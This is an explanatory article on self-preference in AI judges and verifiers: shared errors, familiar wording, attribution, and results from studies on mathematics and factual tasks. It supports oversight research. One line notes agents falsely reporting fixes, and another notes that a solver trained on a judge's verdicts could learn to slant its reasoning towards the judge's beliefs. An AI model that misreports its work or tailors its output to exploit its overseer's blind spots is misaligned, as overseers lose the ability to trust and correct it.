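# Do AI and human overseers trust reasoning that resembles their own?

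## What an overseer is, and what counts as a reasoning style

People and language models increasingly have to judge reasoning that other language models wrote, such as solutions to mathematics problems, code, plans and explanations. An overseer is a person or model that judges such reasoning and whose verdict somebody acts on. Researchers have asked whether overseers favour reasoning that resembles their own. They have also asked how much of any apparent preference comes from better reasoning, shared mistakes, familiar wording or knowledge of who wrote it.

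Suppose a language model must accept or reject each of two solutions to the problem of how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5. The first solution is written much as the model would have written it. It counts 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, adds them, re-checks the addition and answers 53. The second uses a small programming function to test each number and answers 47. The correct answer is 47; the first solution counts the six multiples of 15 twice. If the model accepts the first solution and rejects the second, it may prefer its own way of reasoning. It may also have missed the error because it would have made the same one.

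### How a language model judges

A judge is an overseer that scores, compares, accepts or rejects a piece of work. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) writes the simplest arrangement as $\hat{y} = J(x, C)$, where the judge $J$ takes the work $x$ and some context $C$ and returns a verdict $\hat{y}$. The context, which is also text, usually holds an instruction and the original problem, and sometimes a reference answer or a rubric (a list of criteria). After reading all of this, the judge model either gives its verdict at once or reasons in writing first, depending on the prompt.

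For example, *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) prompts a judge to check the record of an agent, meaning a model that acts through tools such as a browser or a command line. The judge receives one criterion and the whole record, and must answer "satisfied", "violated" or "not_applicable" with a one-sentence reason. For a violation, it must also give the step number and quote the offending action word for word. It must not guess whether the run eventually succeeded.

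Other judges compare candidates. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes judges that see one candidate from judges that see two or more. It also divides verdicts into scores, rankings and selections. When a judge compares candidates, their order can change the winner. A common remedy is to ask twice with the order swapped and record a tie if the answers disagree. A language model assigns a probability to each word it might write next, so *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) measures preference as the probability of a vote for one candidate, instead of only counting votes.

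A verifier is a judge that marks a single solution correct or incorrect, and the solver is the model that produced the solution. A verifier's false acceptance rate, which many papers call the false positive rate, is the share of wrong solutions that it marks correct. The model in the opening case is a verifier, and accepting 53 would raise its false acceptance rate.

Developers use these verdicts to compare models, to filter training data, and as rewards, so that a model learns to produce whatever the judge scores highly. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), a fixed judge is given a source passage that the model in training never sees. It scores each answer criterion by criterion, and the combined scores become the reward. *AudioRSI* (2026), which studies models that reason about sound, uses a copy of the model in training as the judge. The model writes several candidate lines of reasoning, and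 the copy compares them in pairs. Each candidate is rewarded for its average result against the others and for reaching the right final answer. The reward for right answers encourages accuracy, but it is the same for two lines of reasoning that reach the same answer. The copy's verdicts then determine which one earns more, so any preference it has for its own style of reasoning would feed back into the model.

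Agents make the judge's job harder because the written record may leave out what matters. An agent can report that it fixed a file when the file is still broken. You et al. describe judges that reread files, run code or retrieve documents before they decide. Research on such judges is part of scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot fully check unaided. Few people can check a long proof or have time to read everything an agent did in a day.

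Overseers often judge a chain of thought, the written steps that a model produces before its answer. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) treats it as a sequence of sentences followed by a final answer, and many recent models explicitly mark the boundary between the two. The chain may not be an accurate record of how the model reached its answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) tests how far it is, using synthetic school mathematics in which a program can check the written steps. A judge of a chain of thought is therefore judging a text, and two models can produce similar texts without having computed their answers in the same way.

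### Style in people

Psychologists have a much older notion of style. Lacko, Prošek and colleagues (2023), in *Analytic and holistic cognitive style as a set of independent manifests*, define cognitive style as the stable attitudes, preferences or habitual strategies that determine how a person perceives, remembers, thinks and solves problems. One familiar contrast is between analytic people, who attend to detail and like problems with a step-by-step solution, and intuitive people, who judge quickly, by feeling, from a view of the whole (*The Influence of Leader-Follower Cognitive Style Similarity on Followers’ Organizational Citizenship Behaviors*). Style is supposed to differ from ability. According to *Cognitive Style Shaped by Framing*, style is the manner of thinking and ability is its level; more ability is better, but no style is best for every task.

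It is unclear whether anyone has measured a reasoning style. Cuneo, Antonietti and Mohr (2018), in *Unkept promises of cognitive styles*, cite a count of 84 rival models of cognitive style and find problems with both of the usual tests. In one, people look for a simple shape hidden in a complicated figure. Fast and accurate people count as analytic and everyone else as intuitive, so a person who is merely tired or poor at spatial tasks is classed as intuitive. The other is a questionnaire, with items such as "I find detailed, methodical work satisfying", which are hard to tell from items in a personality test. When Cuneo and colleagues gave both tests to students, questionnaire scores were related to personality and hidden-figure scores to general intelligence. The two sets of scores did not correlate with each other, although both tests are supposed to measure the same style.

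Lacko and colleagues are less dismissive. In a preregistered study, they tried six measures on 392 Czech participants, and they still recommend newer tests with hidden figures and with large figures made of small ones. But their results did not fit the theory that analytic and holistic thinking are two separate dimensions. A measure of style may actually measure ability, and this old problem also arises with models.

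### Style in models

A model's reasoning style can mean its habits in working and writing, such as the order of steps, length, checking, hedging and choice of method, regardless of whether the result is right. A model doesn't need a temperament to have a style in this sense. But different observers must be able to agree on the features, and they agree poorly on labels borrowed from human psychology. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026), annotators sorted models' written reasoning into "formal" and "everyday" (intuitive or pragmatic). Their agreement was 0.29 for reasoning models (those trained to write long chains of thought) and 0.15 for ordinary ones, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement on the reasoning models rose to 0.48 when annotators marked explicit signals instead of choosing one overall label.

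Annotators agree even more when the labels are narrower. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) labels each step by its function, such as planning, inferring or restating, and then labels the links between steps. Agreement was 0.89 on the steps and 0.92 on the links, on a similar scale. The annotators had designed the scheme themselves, which must have raised their agreement.

There is good evidence that models have recognisable habits. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to five chat models from 2024 (versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek) and trained a classifier to identify which model wrote each reply. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Much of the difference between models is in word choice, since the classifier was still right 88.9% of the time when the words of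 each reply were shuffled. But it also reached 91.4% on replies that another model had paraphrased, 91.8% on replies translated into Chinese, and 58.1% on one-paragraph summaries. This suggests that the models differ in the content of their replies as well as the wording.

Models in the same family, which share a developer and a base or training recipe, are harder to tell apart. Among four sizes of Qwen2.5, a family from the Chinese company Alibaba, the classifier's accuracy fell to 59.8%, against 25% for guessing. Training can also make unrelated models more alike. When Sun and colleagues trained two unrelated base models on the same dialogues from ChatGPT, accuracy at telling them apart dropped from 96.5% to 59.8%. A judge may therefore encounter a style similar to its own in a model from a different company.

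The finding also holds for chains of thought, not just replies to chat prompts. Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Your thoughts tell who you are*, had a language model describe how two models' reasoning differed, then used those descriptions to identify which model had written new chains. Accuracy was 80–100% for pairs that differed substantially in size, base model or speciality, and lower for pairs with the same base. According to the descriptions, small models keep restating one fact, and a model specialised in code sometimes writes Python functions to solve mathematics problems, much like the second solution in the opening case.

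In *ReasonOps*, Lee, Queen and Zou (2026) studied a larger sample of 44,662 chains from 12 reasoning models. They grouped sentences by their first three words and found seven recurring moves, including backtracking ("wait, no"), hypothesising and inferring. Every model used all seven, but a classifier given the mixture and order of moves, along with the opening phrases, identified which model wrote a chain 79.9% of the time, against 8.3% for guessing. Most errors confused models from the same family. Because the classifier used both moves and phrases, its overall accuracy doesn't show how much of the difference between models is structure and how much is wording.

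*ReasoningFlow*, by contrast, compared 1,260 chains from five models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and argumentation, and found that they clustered by task more than by model. Two ordinary models from different developers differed noticeably in structure, with a divergence of 0.083 on a scale where 0 means identical. The reasoning models built on them differed by only 0.010. The findings are compatible, since a classifier with thousands of examples can pick up differences too slight to matter much to a reader. Still, it would be unwise to assume that two reasoning models from rival companies write out their reasoning in very different ways. They may differ in phrasing and small habits but follow nearly the same overall plan.

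Reasoning style is also related to ability in models, as it is in people. Chen and colleagues steered smaller Qwen3 models towards the reasoning habits of the largest one, which raised their accuracy on hard science questions by 3.3–5.7%. In the *ReasonOps* data, correct chains on easy problems moved forward steadily, while wrong ones contained more hedging and backtracking. That difference alone predicted correctness fairly well on easy problems, but not at all on hard ones. A judge that favours confident, forward-moving reasoning would therefore often be right on easy problems, but the preference wouldn't help it on hard ones.

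### Four causes of the same score

Self-preference means a judge rates its own work above other work. This is harmful when the judge's work is worse or wrong. At least four causes can produce self-preference, and a raw score can't be used to tell them apart.

A judge may prefer its own work because that work is better, which would not be a bias. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) reports that stronger models prefer their own outputs more, and that much of this preference matches objectively better performance.

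A judge and an author may share errors, meaning that they get the same questions wrong more often than their accuracies would predict by chance. A model that would itself answer 53 tends to accept a solution that gives 53, whoever wrote it. Roytburg and colleagues compare such a judge to a student who cannot solve a problem unaided and then sees it as a multiple-choice question. The student may guess or rely on shallow cues. They therefore count as self-preference only the extra probability that a judge gives to its own inferior answer over a similarly inferior answer from another model.

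Separately, a judge may score text higher because its wording is familiar, whatever its content. Text that a model could easily have written itself has low perplexity for that model, meaning that the model can predict its words well.

Finally, the judge may know who wrote a text from a label or infer it from clues. This information about authorship is called attribution, and a model's ability to tell its own text from others' is called self-recognition. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that changing the author label shifted the scores of otherwise identical texts, which neither quality nor wording can explain.

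Take the statement "the judge prefers its own answers 60% of the time". Suppose a judge compares its own solution with a rival's on 100 problems. Exactly one of the two solutions is right each time, and both carry their authors' names. The judge always votes for its own solution when that solution is right. The invented figures below show what happens if there is only one cause.

| Only cause at work | Votes for own solution when it is right | Votes for own solution when it is wrong | Raw score | Wrong votes left after rewording | Wrong votes left after removing names |
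|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better work | 60 | 0 | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Shared errors | 50 | 10 | 60% | 10 | 10 |
| Familiar wording | 50 | 10 | 60% | 0 | 10 |
| Known author | 50 | 10 | 60% | 10 | 0 |

The raw score is the same in every row. An answer key identifies the judge whose work is better, because that judge never votes for a wrong solution. Telling the other three apart requires an experiment that changes only the wording or only the names. In real cases, the causes can overlap. If a judge infers the author from the wording, for example, rewording removes two causes at once. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) instead compares a judge's own outputs with others of similar length, similar perplexity or the same self-recognition verdict.

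Preference and quality do get confused in practice. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had four model families judge one another's answers in pairs, producing 9,312 verdicts, with no judge seeing its own output. Measured by how much more support a judge gives its own family than it gives the others, Qwen looked strongly biased (0.160) and Yi, a family from another Chinese developer, looked unbiased (−0.004). But this measure had a correlation of 0.95 with the general strength of each family's answers.

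The algebra shows why. Write the average support that judge $j$ gives candidate family $c$ as

$$P(j,c) = \mu + a_j + b_c + \gamma_{jc},$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_j$ the judge's general generosity, $b_c$ the candidate's general strength and $\gamma_{jc}$ whatever is peculiar to that pairing. With four families, the obvious measure for family $f$ works out as $\tfrac{4}{3}(b_f + \gamma_{ff})$, so strength and favouritism arrive as a single sum. Awuni and colleagues instead held the candidate fixed and changed the judge, asking whether Qwen's answers do better before a Qwen judge than before the other three. That comparison gives $\tfrac{4}{3}\gamma_{ff}$, and the strength term is gone. Qwen and Yi then came out level at 0.076, with Gemma, from Google, at 0.084 and Llama, from Meta, at 0.034. Those lifts of roughly 3 to 8 percentage points no longer depend on how good a family's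 answers are in general, but shared errors, familiar wording and inferred authorship could each still account for them.

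## Why a judge might favour reasoning like its own

If a Qwen judge favours Qwen's answers by a few percentage points, the cause could be shared errors or familiar wording rather than a preference for Qwen's writing style. The judge may also have reached its own conclusion about the problem and treated the solver's agreement as evidence that the solver is reliable, which is often sensible. Only some experiments can distinguish these explanations.

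### Shared errors

A judge without an answer key has to work out the right answer another way, most obviously by attempting the problem itself. A commenter on a forum post about the 2024 study *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* argues that a model evaluates an answer by implicitly answering the question itself and comparing the two results. By this reasoning, two copies of one model will agree more often than two different models, so a model is more likely to mark its copy's answer correct. The commenter expects the same of two people, or of one person on two occasions.

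To estimate how large this effect could be, suppose that a solver and a judge each answer 80% of a set of five-option questions correctly, and that the judge accepts an answer only if it matches its own. Out of 1,000 questions, the solver gets 800 right and 200 wrong. If the two make errors independently, the judge also gets 640 of those 800 questions right, and accepts the solver's answers to them. Of the 200 questions the solver gets wrong, the judge also gets 40 wrong. If its mistakes are spread evenly across the four wrong options, it picks the same option as the solver on 10 of those 40. The judge therefore accepts 10 of the solver's 200 wrong answers, a false acceptance rate of 5%, and 640 of the 650 answers it accepts are right.

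Now suppose both models are still 80% accurate but tend to get the same questions wrong. The judge errs on 140 (70%) of the 200 questions that the solver gets wrong, and in 80% of those 140 cases it picks the same wrong option, so it accepts 112 wrong answers. Its other 60 errors fall on questions that the solver gets right, so it accepts 740 of the 800 right answers.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
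|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 800 | 640 | 740 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 200 | 10 | 112 |
| False acceptance rate | 5% | 56% |
| Accepted answers that are right (precision) | 98.5% | 86.9% |
| Verdicts that are correct | 83.0% | 82.8% |

The judge in this example looks only at the final answer, so it has no preference for any style of reasoning. Yet if the two columns described two equally accurate solvers, a stranger and a sibling, the judge would accept 65% of the stranger's answers and 85% of the sibling's. Anyone who looked only at acceptance rates would report a 20-point preference for the sibling.

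The proportion of correct verdicts barely changes, because a judge that shares the solver's errors also shares its successes and accepts 100 more right answers. Someone comparing verifiers by overall accuracy would therefore see little difference between the two situations. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) finds that a verifier's accuracy alone poorly predicts how much it improves a solver, and recommends using the solver's accuracy together with the verifier's precision. In the example, keeping only accepted answers raises accuracy from 80% to 98.5% when errors are independent, but only to about 87% when they overlap.

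For a judge that solves and compares, the false acceptance rate is always the product of two probabilities:

$$\text{FAR} = P(\text{judge wrong} \mid \text{solver wrong}) \times P(\text{same wrong answer} \mid \text{both wrong}).$$

A perfect copy of the solver that always gave the same answer would have both probabilities equal to 1 and accept everything. On open-ended problems, the second probability should be close to zero for unrelated reasoners, because there are so many possible wrong answers. It rises when one mistake is tempting, like the double counting that leads to 53 in the opening case.

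The two models' errors in the worked example are strongly correlated, at 0.625. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of only 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. With that lower correlation and the same 80% chance of matching wrong options, the example would still give a false acceptance rate of about 29%.

Any two models will make some of the same errors because some questions are hard for everyone, and a judge may simply be lenient. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, addresses both problems by looking only at wrong answers and adjusting for each verifier's general leniency, differences between the models that wrote the answers, and the dataset. Every verifier was still more likely to accept its own errors than those of other models. This fits the shared-error account, but the adjustment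 doesn't remove differences in writing, and the study lists answer style as a possible cause alongside shared blind spots.

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had five models judge pairs of answers to mathematics, reasoning and finance questions. Human analysts had marked one answer in each pair right and the other wrong. The researchers measured each model's agreement with the analysts using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement. With no reference answer, GPT-4o scored 0.51 on questions it could answer itself and 0.28 on questions it could not. When the researchers gave it its own answer as the reference, the scores became 0.78 and 0.14. Comparing explicitly with its own answer therefore helped GPT-4o when that answer was right, and may have lowered its score when the answer was wrong, although the margins of error there are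 too wide to be sure.

A kappa of 0.28 is still better than chance, which suggests that a judge can sometimes recognise a good solution to a problem it would have got wrong. *Hard2Verify* (2025) has more direct evidence. Three models checked their own solutions to difficult mathematics problems step by step, and they consistently judged a larger share of the steps correctly than they had written correctly. A judge that approved every step would have scored the same on both, so these models must have flagged more wrong steps than correct ones. The simple calculation is best read as describing a judge that never checks the steps.

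### Familiar wording

Shared errors concern what a solution claims, and familiarity concerns its wording. The usual measure of familiarity is perplexity. For a text made of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$ (words or pieces of words) that follows a prompt $c$, the perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x \mid c) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid c, x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading everything before it. Suppose that a judge reads the three words "subtract the overlap" and gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. If it gives the words "remove shared multiples" probabilities of 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32, their perplexity is 16, although in context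 they describe the same step. Another model might find the second phrase more predictable, so perplexity always depends on the reader as well as the text.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose that models prefer their own text because they find it predictable (it has low perplexity for them). If a model rates all predictable text highly, it will rate its own text highly even without recognising it. Most of the models they tested favoured predictable answers more than people did, regardless of who wrote them. They suggest that this preference comes from training, in which models learn to predict large amounts of ordinary text and then dialogues that people liked. Text that a model still finds hard to predict after this may come from a subject it doesn't understand well.

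That would make perplexity a rough but useful cue to quality, at least some of the time. But Wataoka and colleagues also give an example in which the two answers don't seem to differ in substance. When a user asked for a list of blue items, GPT-4 explained that it could not see physical objects before giving its list, while GPT-3.5 just gave a list. A human evaluator preferred GPT-3.5's answer, and GPT-4 preferred its own. Wataoka and colleagues could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4, so the example illustrates the idea but does not test it.

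The proposal has a precedent in psychology. *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth* (Reber and Schwarz, 1999) describes an experiment in which 229 students saw statements of the form "City A is in Country B" on a white screen. The students more often judged a statement true if its colour made it easy to read. *Processing of veracity cues* reports that this happened whether or not the statement was true. The effect was small, about 0.13 standard deviations.

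People's preference for easily read text may not be fixed, however. In *Reversing the Truth Effect*, participants first learned from examples in which easily read statements tended to be false, and afterwards they judged such statements true less often. The paper's explanation is that people normally learn that ease and truth go together, and so use ease as a cue. If something similar holds for language models, their preference for predictable text depends on their training, and different training could weaken or reverse it. The comparison is loose, because showing a statement in a hard-to-read colour doesn't change the probability of its words, and a model's low perplexity on a text is not an experience of ease.

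A bigger difficulty is that perplexity depends on a text's content as well as its phrasing. A judge that would itself have answered 53 will assign the token "53" a high probability, so shared errors lower perplexity. Perplexity could therefore correlate with scores even if the judge scored only the answers. Even so, the correlation is modest. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), which compares answers written in different languages, reports a correlation of around −0.3 to −0.4, which corresponds to roughly 9–16% of the variation in preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* finds some self-preference even among the texts with the lowest perplexity for each judge. On this evidence, familiarity could be one cause of self-preference but is unlikely to be the only one.

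### Trusting a source that agrees

A judge might also favour agreement for good reasons. In *Media Bias and Reputation*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006) argue that readers who are unsure of a newspaper's quality should think better of it when its reports match their expectations, because an accurate newspaper is more likely to report what is probably true. This follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, even if readers have no fondness for familiar opinions.

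Take a judge that is 80% confident that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. It thinks that a solver is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or poor (right 50% of the time). A good solver will say yes with probability $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$, and a poor one with probability 0.5. If the solver says yes, the probability that it is good becomes

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.74}{0.5 \times 0.74 + 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 0.60.$$

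If the solver says no, the same calculation gives about 0.34. A judge that was 50% confident would learn nothing about the solver from either answer. A judge that was certain would move to 0.64 if the solver agreed with it, or to 0.17 if the solver disagreed.

The argument holds only if the judge's own view is better than chance and the solver's errors are unrelated to the judge's. The calculation above meets the second condition by assuming that a poor solver says yes half the time, whatever the judge believes. Now suppose that a poor solver learned from the same sources as the judge and repeats the judge's view 95% of the time. A good solver would still say yes with probability 0.74, so a yes is now more likely to come from a poor solver. Agreement should lower the probability that the solver is good from 0.50 to about 0.44, and disagreement should raise it to about 0.84. A judge that doesn't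 know about the shared sources will keep using the first calculation and draw the opposite conclusion.

It doesn't take much common bias to do serious damage. Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024), in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, model a person who never learns the truth, but watches over a long period how well a source's reports correlate with their own reasoning. Let $a$ be the correlation of the person's reasoning with the truth, and $b$ its correlation with some systematic lean that has nothing to do with the truth. Let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be the same quantities for the source. The person's reasoning and the source's reports will then have a correlation of $a\alpha + b\beta$. Someone who knows $a$ but believes that their own reasoning has no lean will divide by $a$ to estimate the source's accuracy, and will arrive at

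$$\text{trust} = \alpha + \frac{b\beta}{a}.$$

The second term is the error. It is large when $a$ is small, so weak reasoners are the most exposed to it. For example, let $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.1$, and compare a neutral source with accuracy 0.7 to a like-minded source for which $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 0.5. The person's trust in the neutral source is 0.70, which is correct, but their trust in the like-minded source is 0.75, so they prefer the worse source. If $a$ were 0.8, their trust in the like-minded source would be about 0.56 and they would choose correctly.

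Gentzkow and colleagues have politics in mind, but their algebra isn't specific to it. A misconception common in two models' training data could have the same effect as a political leaning. They also consider whether people should stop relying on their own reasoning, but a person who trusted nothing at the outset could never tell an accurate source from one that is reliably wrong. Admitting that one's reasoning might be slightly biased doesn't help much either, since the main results still hold.

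This argument describes what a sensible judge would do, and language models may not do it. Many model judges see one solution at a time and keep no record of who was right before. But the earlier steps of a long solution can serve as a record. A judge may find that the first ten steps match its own reasoning and then accept an eleventh that it cannot check. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, newspapers slant their reports towards what readers already believe in order to look reliable, and this can leave everyone worse off. Training a solver on a judge's verdicts could create a similar incentive to slant its reasoning towards what the judge already believes.

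### What each explanation predicts

The table sets out what should happen to a judge's preference if only one explanation is true.

| Change | Shared errors | Familiar wording | Trust in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the judge's own solution but keep its steps and answer | No change | Preference shrinks | No change |
| Give the judge the right answer, which it uses | Judge stops accepting the shared errors | Preference remains between solutions that are both right | Judge relies on the answer instead of on agreement |
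| Use a judge from another family | Preference shrinks if the new judge makes different errors | Preference shrinks if the new judge finds the wording less predictable | Preference shrinks if the new judge holds different beliefs |
| Show that the solver agreed with the judge on earlier questions | No change | No change | Trust rises, even on questions that the judge cannot answer |

Rewording a solution that resembles the judge's own is the best test of familiarity, because it leaves any shared mistake in place. If familiarity affects the judge, putting a rival's solution into the judge's usual phrasing should also raise the rival's score. Both edits must leave the reasoning unchanged, which is hard. Dropping a check or clarifying a vague step changes the quality of the work.

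Giving a judge the correct answer should remove most of the effect of shared errors, and there is evidence that it does. Krumdick and colleagues found that a correct human-written solution raised GPT-4o's kappa to 0.80 on questions it had answered incorrectly, close to the 0.86 on those it had answered correctly. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) found no significant self-preference when judges had reference answers. But in Krumdick and colleagues' data, even judges with a human reference accepted their own wrong answers somewhat more often than other models'. This remaining preference could come from familiar wording or from judges not fully using the reference.

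Judges sometimes ignore a reference that conflicts with their beliefs. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with false ones and asked 13 models to grade strictly against the reference they were given. On one set of science questions, this reduced GPT-4o's grading accuracy from 98.5% to 49.8%, but GPT-5's only from 97.6% to 95.3%. The drop nearly disappeared when the replacement matched what the judge already believed, so the judges could follow the instructions when nothing conflicted with their beliefs. *Task Matters* (2025) also found, in a small check of 50 examples, that GPT-4o leaned towards its own knowledge. The references in *No Free Labels* may have worked better because they were true and included full working, which gives a mistaken judge a reason to revise its answer. If self-preference persists when the judge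 has an answer key, researchers should check that the judge used the key before attributing the preference to style.

Using a judge from another model family is a reasonable precaution under all three explanations, so it does little to show which one is correct. It may also fail under all three if both families learned from similar text. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* reports that verifiers accept more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions are distributed more like their own, but similar solutions can share errors, phrasing or both. A more informative test would use a judge from another family that makes the same errors as the solver but assigns a low probability to its wording. If shared errors explain the higher acceptance, that judge should accept the solver's wrong answers about as often as a judge from the solver's own family would.

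## Self-preference tested against known answers

A language model may prefer its own summary of a news article to another model's because its own is better. Early studies of self-preference could not easily distinguish this from bias, because most of them used summaries or chat replies, which have no answer key. In the 2024 study *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, for example, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 compared their own summaries with summaries by people and by Llama 2, a weaker model. GPT-4 was probably right to prefer its own summaries to Llama 2's at least some of the time. Some early studies also gave each judge a different set of rivals, so a judge with weaker rivals would look more biased.

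Mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and programming exercises avoid part of this difficulty because a program can check the final number, the chosen letter, or whether the code passes its tests. If a judge votes for its own wrong solution over a rival's correct one, the vote is a mistake, however well the wrong solution reads. But these checks can miss bad reasoning that reaches the right answer.

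### Votes with and without good reason

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* took this approach with models from seven families: Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Mistral, Phi, GPT and DeepSeek. The main judges were eleven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 3 to 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Each judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven rivals, which ranged from the small Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o. The judge saw each pair of answers in both orders, without the models' names. The tasks were 500 mathematics problems (MATH500), 1,000 multiple-choice questions from a test of factual knowledge (MMLU), and Python exercises (MBPP+).

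The researchers focused on contested problems, where exactly one of the two answers was right. Their "legitimate self-preference ratio" is how often a judge was right when it voted for its own answer on these problems. Their "harmful self-preference propensity" is how often the judge voted for its own answer on those where its answer was wrong.

Suppose a judge and a rival have 100 contested problems, and the judge is right on 90 of them. It votes for itself on 88 of those 90, and on 8 of the 10 it got wrong. Its legitimate ratio is 88 out of its 96 votes for itself, or about 92%, and its harmful propensity is 8 out of 10, or 80%. Both figures can be high because a strong judge has few wrong answers to vote for.

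When Qwen2.5-72B, the largest Qwen judge, voted for its own answer to a contested mathematics problem, that answer was right 97% of the time. When its answer was wrong, it still voted for it 86% of the time. On factual questions, the two figures were 84% and 73.5%. In all three tasks, stronger models voted for their own answers more often, and more of those votes were correct. Stronger models also tended to vote for their own answers more often when those answers were wrong, although this was less clear for code.

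However, a high legitimate ratio is weak evidence of good judging. If the judge in the example had always voted for itself, its ratio would have been 90%, and it would have picked the right answer on 90 of the 100 problems, as many as before. Models that solved more problems were also more accurate judges (the correlations were between 0.71 and 0.90), but some correlation would appear even if every judge always voted for itself, because better solvers are right on more of the contested problems. This weakens the study's advice to choose judges partly by how well they perform the task themselves.

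The 86% figure is an average that gives each of the seven rivals equal weight. Against five of them, Qwen2.5-72B voted for itself every time it was wrong, but against GPT-4o and Mistral-Small it did so only about half the time. A model this strong seldom loses to Llama-3.2-1B on a mathematics problem, so some of those 100% rates probably come from a handful of cases. The pattern also differs between model families. On mathematics, Llama-3.3-70B had a harmful propensity of 34%, almost the same as the 33% of the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B.

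On factual questions, how often judges voted for their own wrong answers depended heavily on the rival model. The nine larger judges did so 88–100% of the time when Llama-3.2-1B had the right answer, but only 11–31% of the time when GPT-4o did. Self-preference alone would not produce such a gap. One likely reason is that GPT-4o explains its correct answers convincingly, whereas a very small model sometimes picks the right letter by luck and explains it poorly, though the answer key marks both as correct.

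### Reasoning before the verdict

In these tests the judges gave their verdicts immediately, as a single letter. The researchers also asked five of the judges to reason first. They also tested versions of the same five base models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to write long chains of thought. On mathematics, the ordinary judges wrote roughly 100 to 240 tokens before a verdict, and the reasoning versions wrote roughly 800 to 1,500.

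| Judge and task | Harmful propensity, no reasoning | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 57% | 19% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, mathematics | 71% | 56% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, code | 50% | 30% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, factual questions | 76% | 57% | 56% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, factual questions | 73% | 69% | 62% |

Reasoning helped least on factual questions, which makes sense because a judge can find a slip in a calculation or a program by working through it, but can't learn a missing fact by thinking longer. The comparison between no reasoning and short reasoning is more reliable than the one with long reasoning, since the same model is judging the same answers. The long-reasoning judges wrote different answers, and so got different problems wrong.

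### A control for poor judging

A judge that votes for its own wrong answer may just be unable to tell which answer is right. Roytburg and colleagues argue that earlier studies, including the one above, did not control for this, and they propose the following procedure.

1. Take a problem on which the judge's own answer is worse than a rival's, according to the answer key.
2. Show the judge both answers, in both orders, and record the average probability that it votes for its own.
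3. Find other models whose answers to this problem were also worse than the rival's. Put each of them in the place of the judge's own answer, and record the average probability that the judge votes for it.
4. Subtract this probability from the one in step 2, and average the differences over all such problems.

In the counting problem, suppose the judge answered 53 and its rival gave the correct answer, 47. The judge votes for its own answer with probability 0.55. Another model answered 52, and the judge votes for that answer over the same rival's with probability 0.45. Earlier studies would have counted all of the 0.55 as harmful self-preference. With the control, 0.45 of that counts as poor judging, which leaves an excess of 0.10, or 10 percentage points.

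Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiments of four earlier studies in this way, using 16 models as judges, nine datasets and 37,448 evaluation pairs. The datasets cover the three tasks above, reading comprehension, general instructions, truthfulness, translation and two collections of news summaries. Only the three tasks above and reading comprehension have an answer key. For the others, the researchers used uninvolved language models to decide which answers were worse, so those results depend on those models' preferences.

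The table gives results for the largest and smallest judges in each family on the three original tasks. Each cell shows the probability that the judge votes for its own wrong answer, followed by the excess left after the subtraction. The starting figures differ from those in the earlier study partly because they average probabilities instead of counting votes.

| Judge | Mathematics | Factual questions | Code |
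|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 54.1 → 20.0 | 62.0 → 19.3 | 25.8 → 10.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 48.1 → −1.5 | 53.9 → 2.8 | 50.1 → −0.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21.4 → −3.8 | 65.4 → 23.3 | 38.7 → 9.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.6 → −5.1 | 18.7 → −12.6 | 28.0 → −0.3 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 42.7 → 1.4 | 43.2 → 0.9 | 41.0 → 8.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 40.8 → −1.6 | 33.9 → −5.9 | 22.9 → 0.0 |

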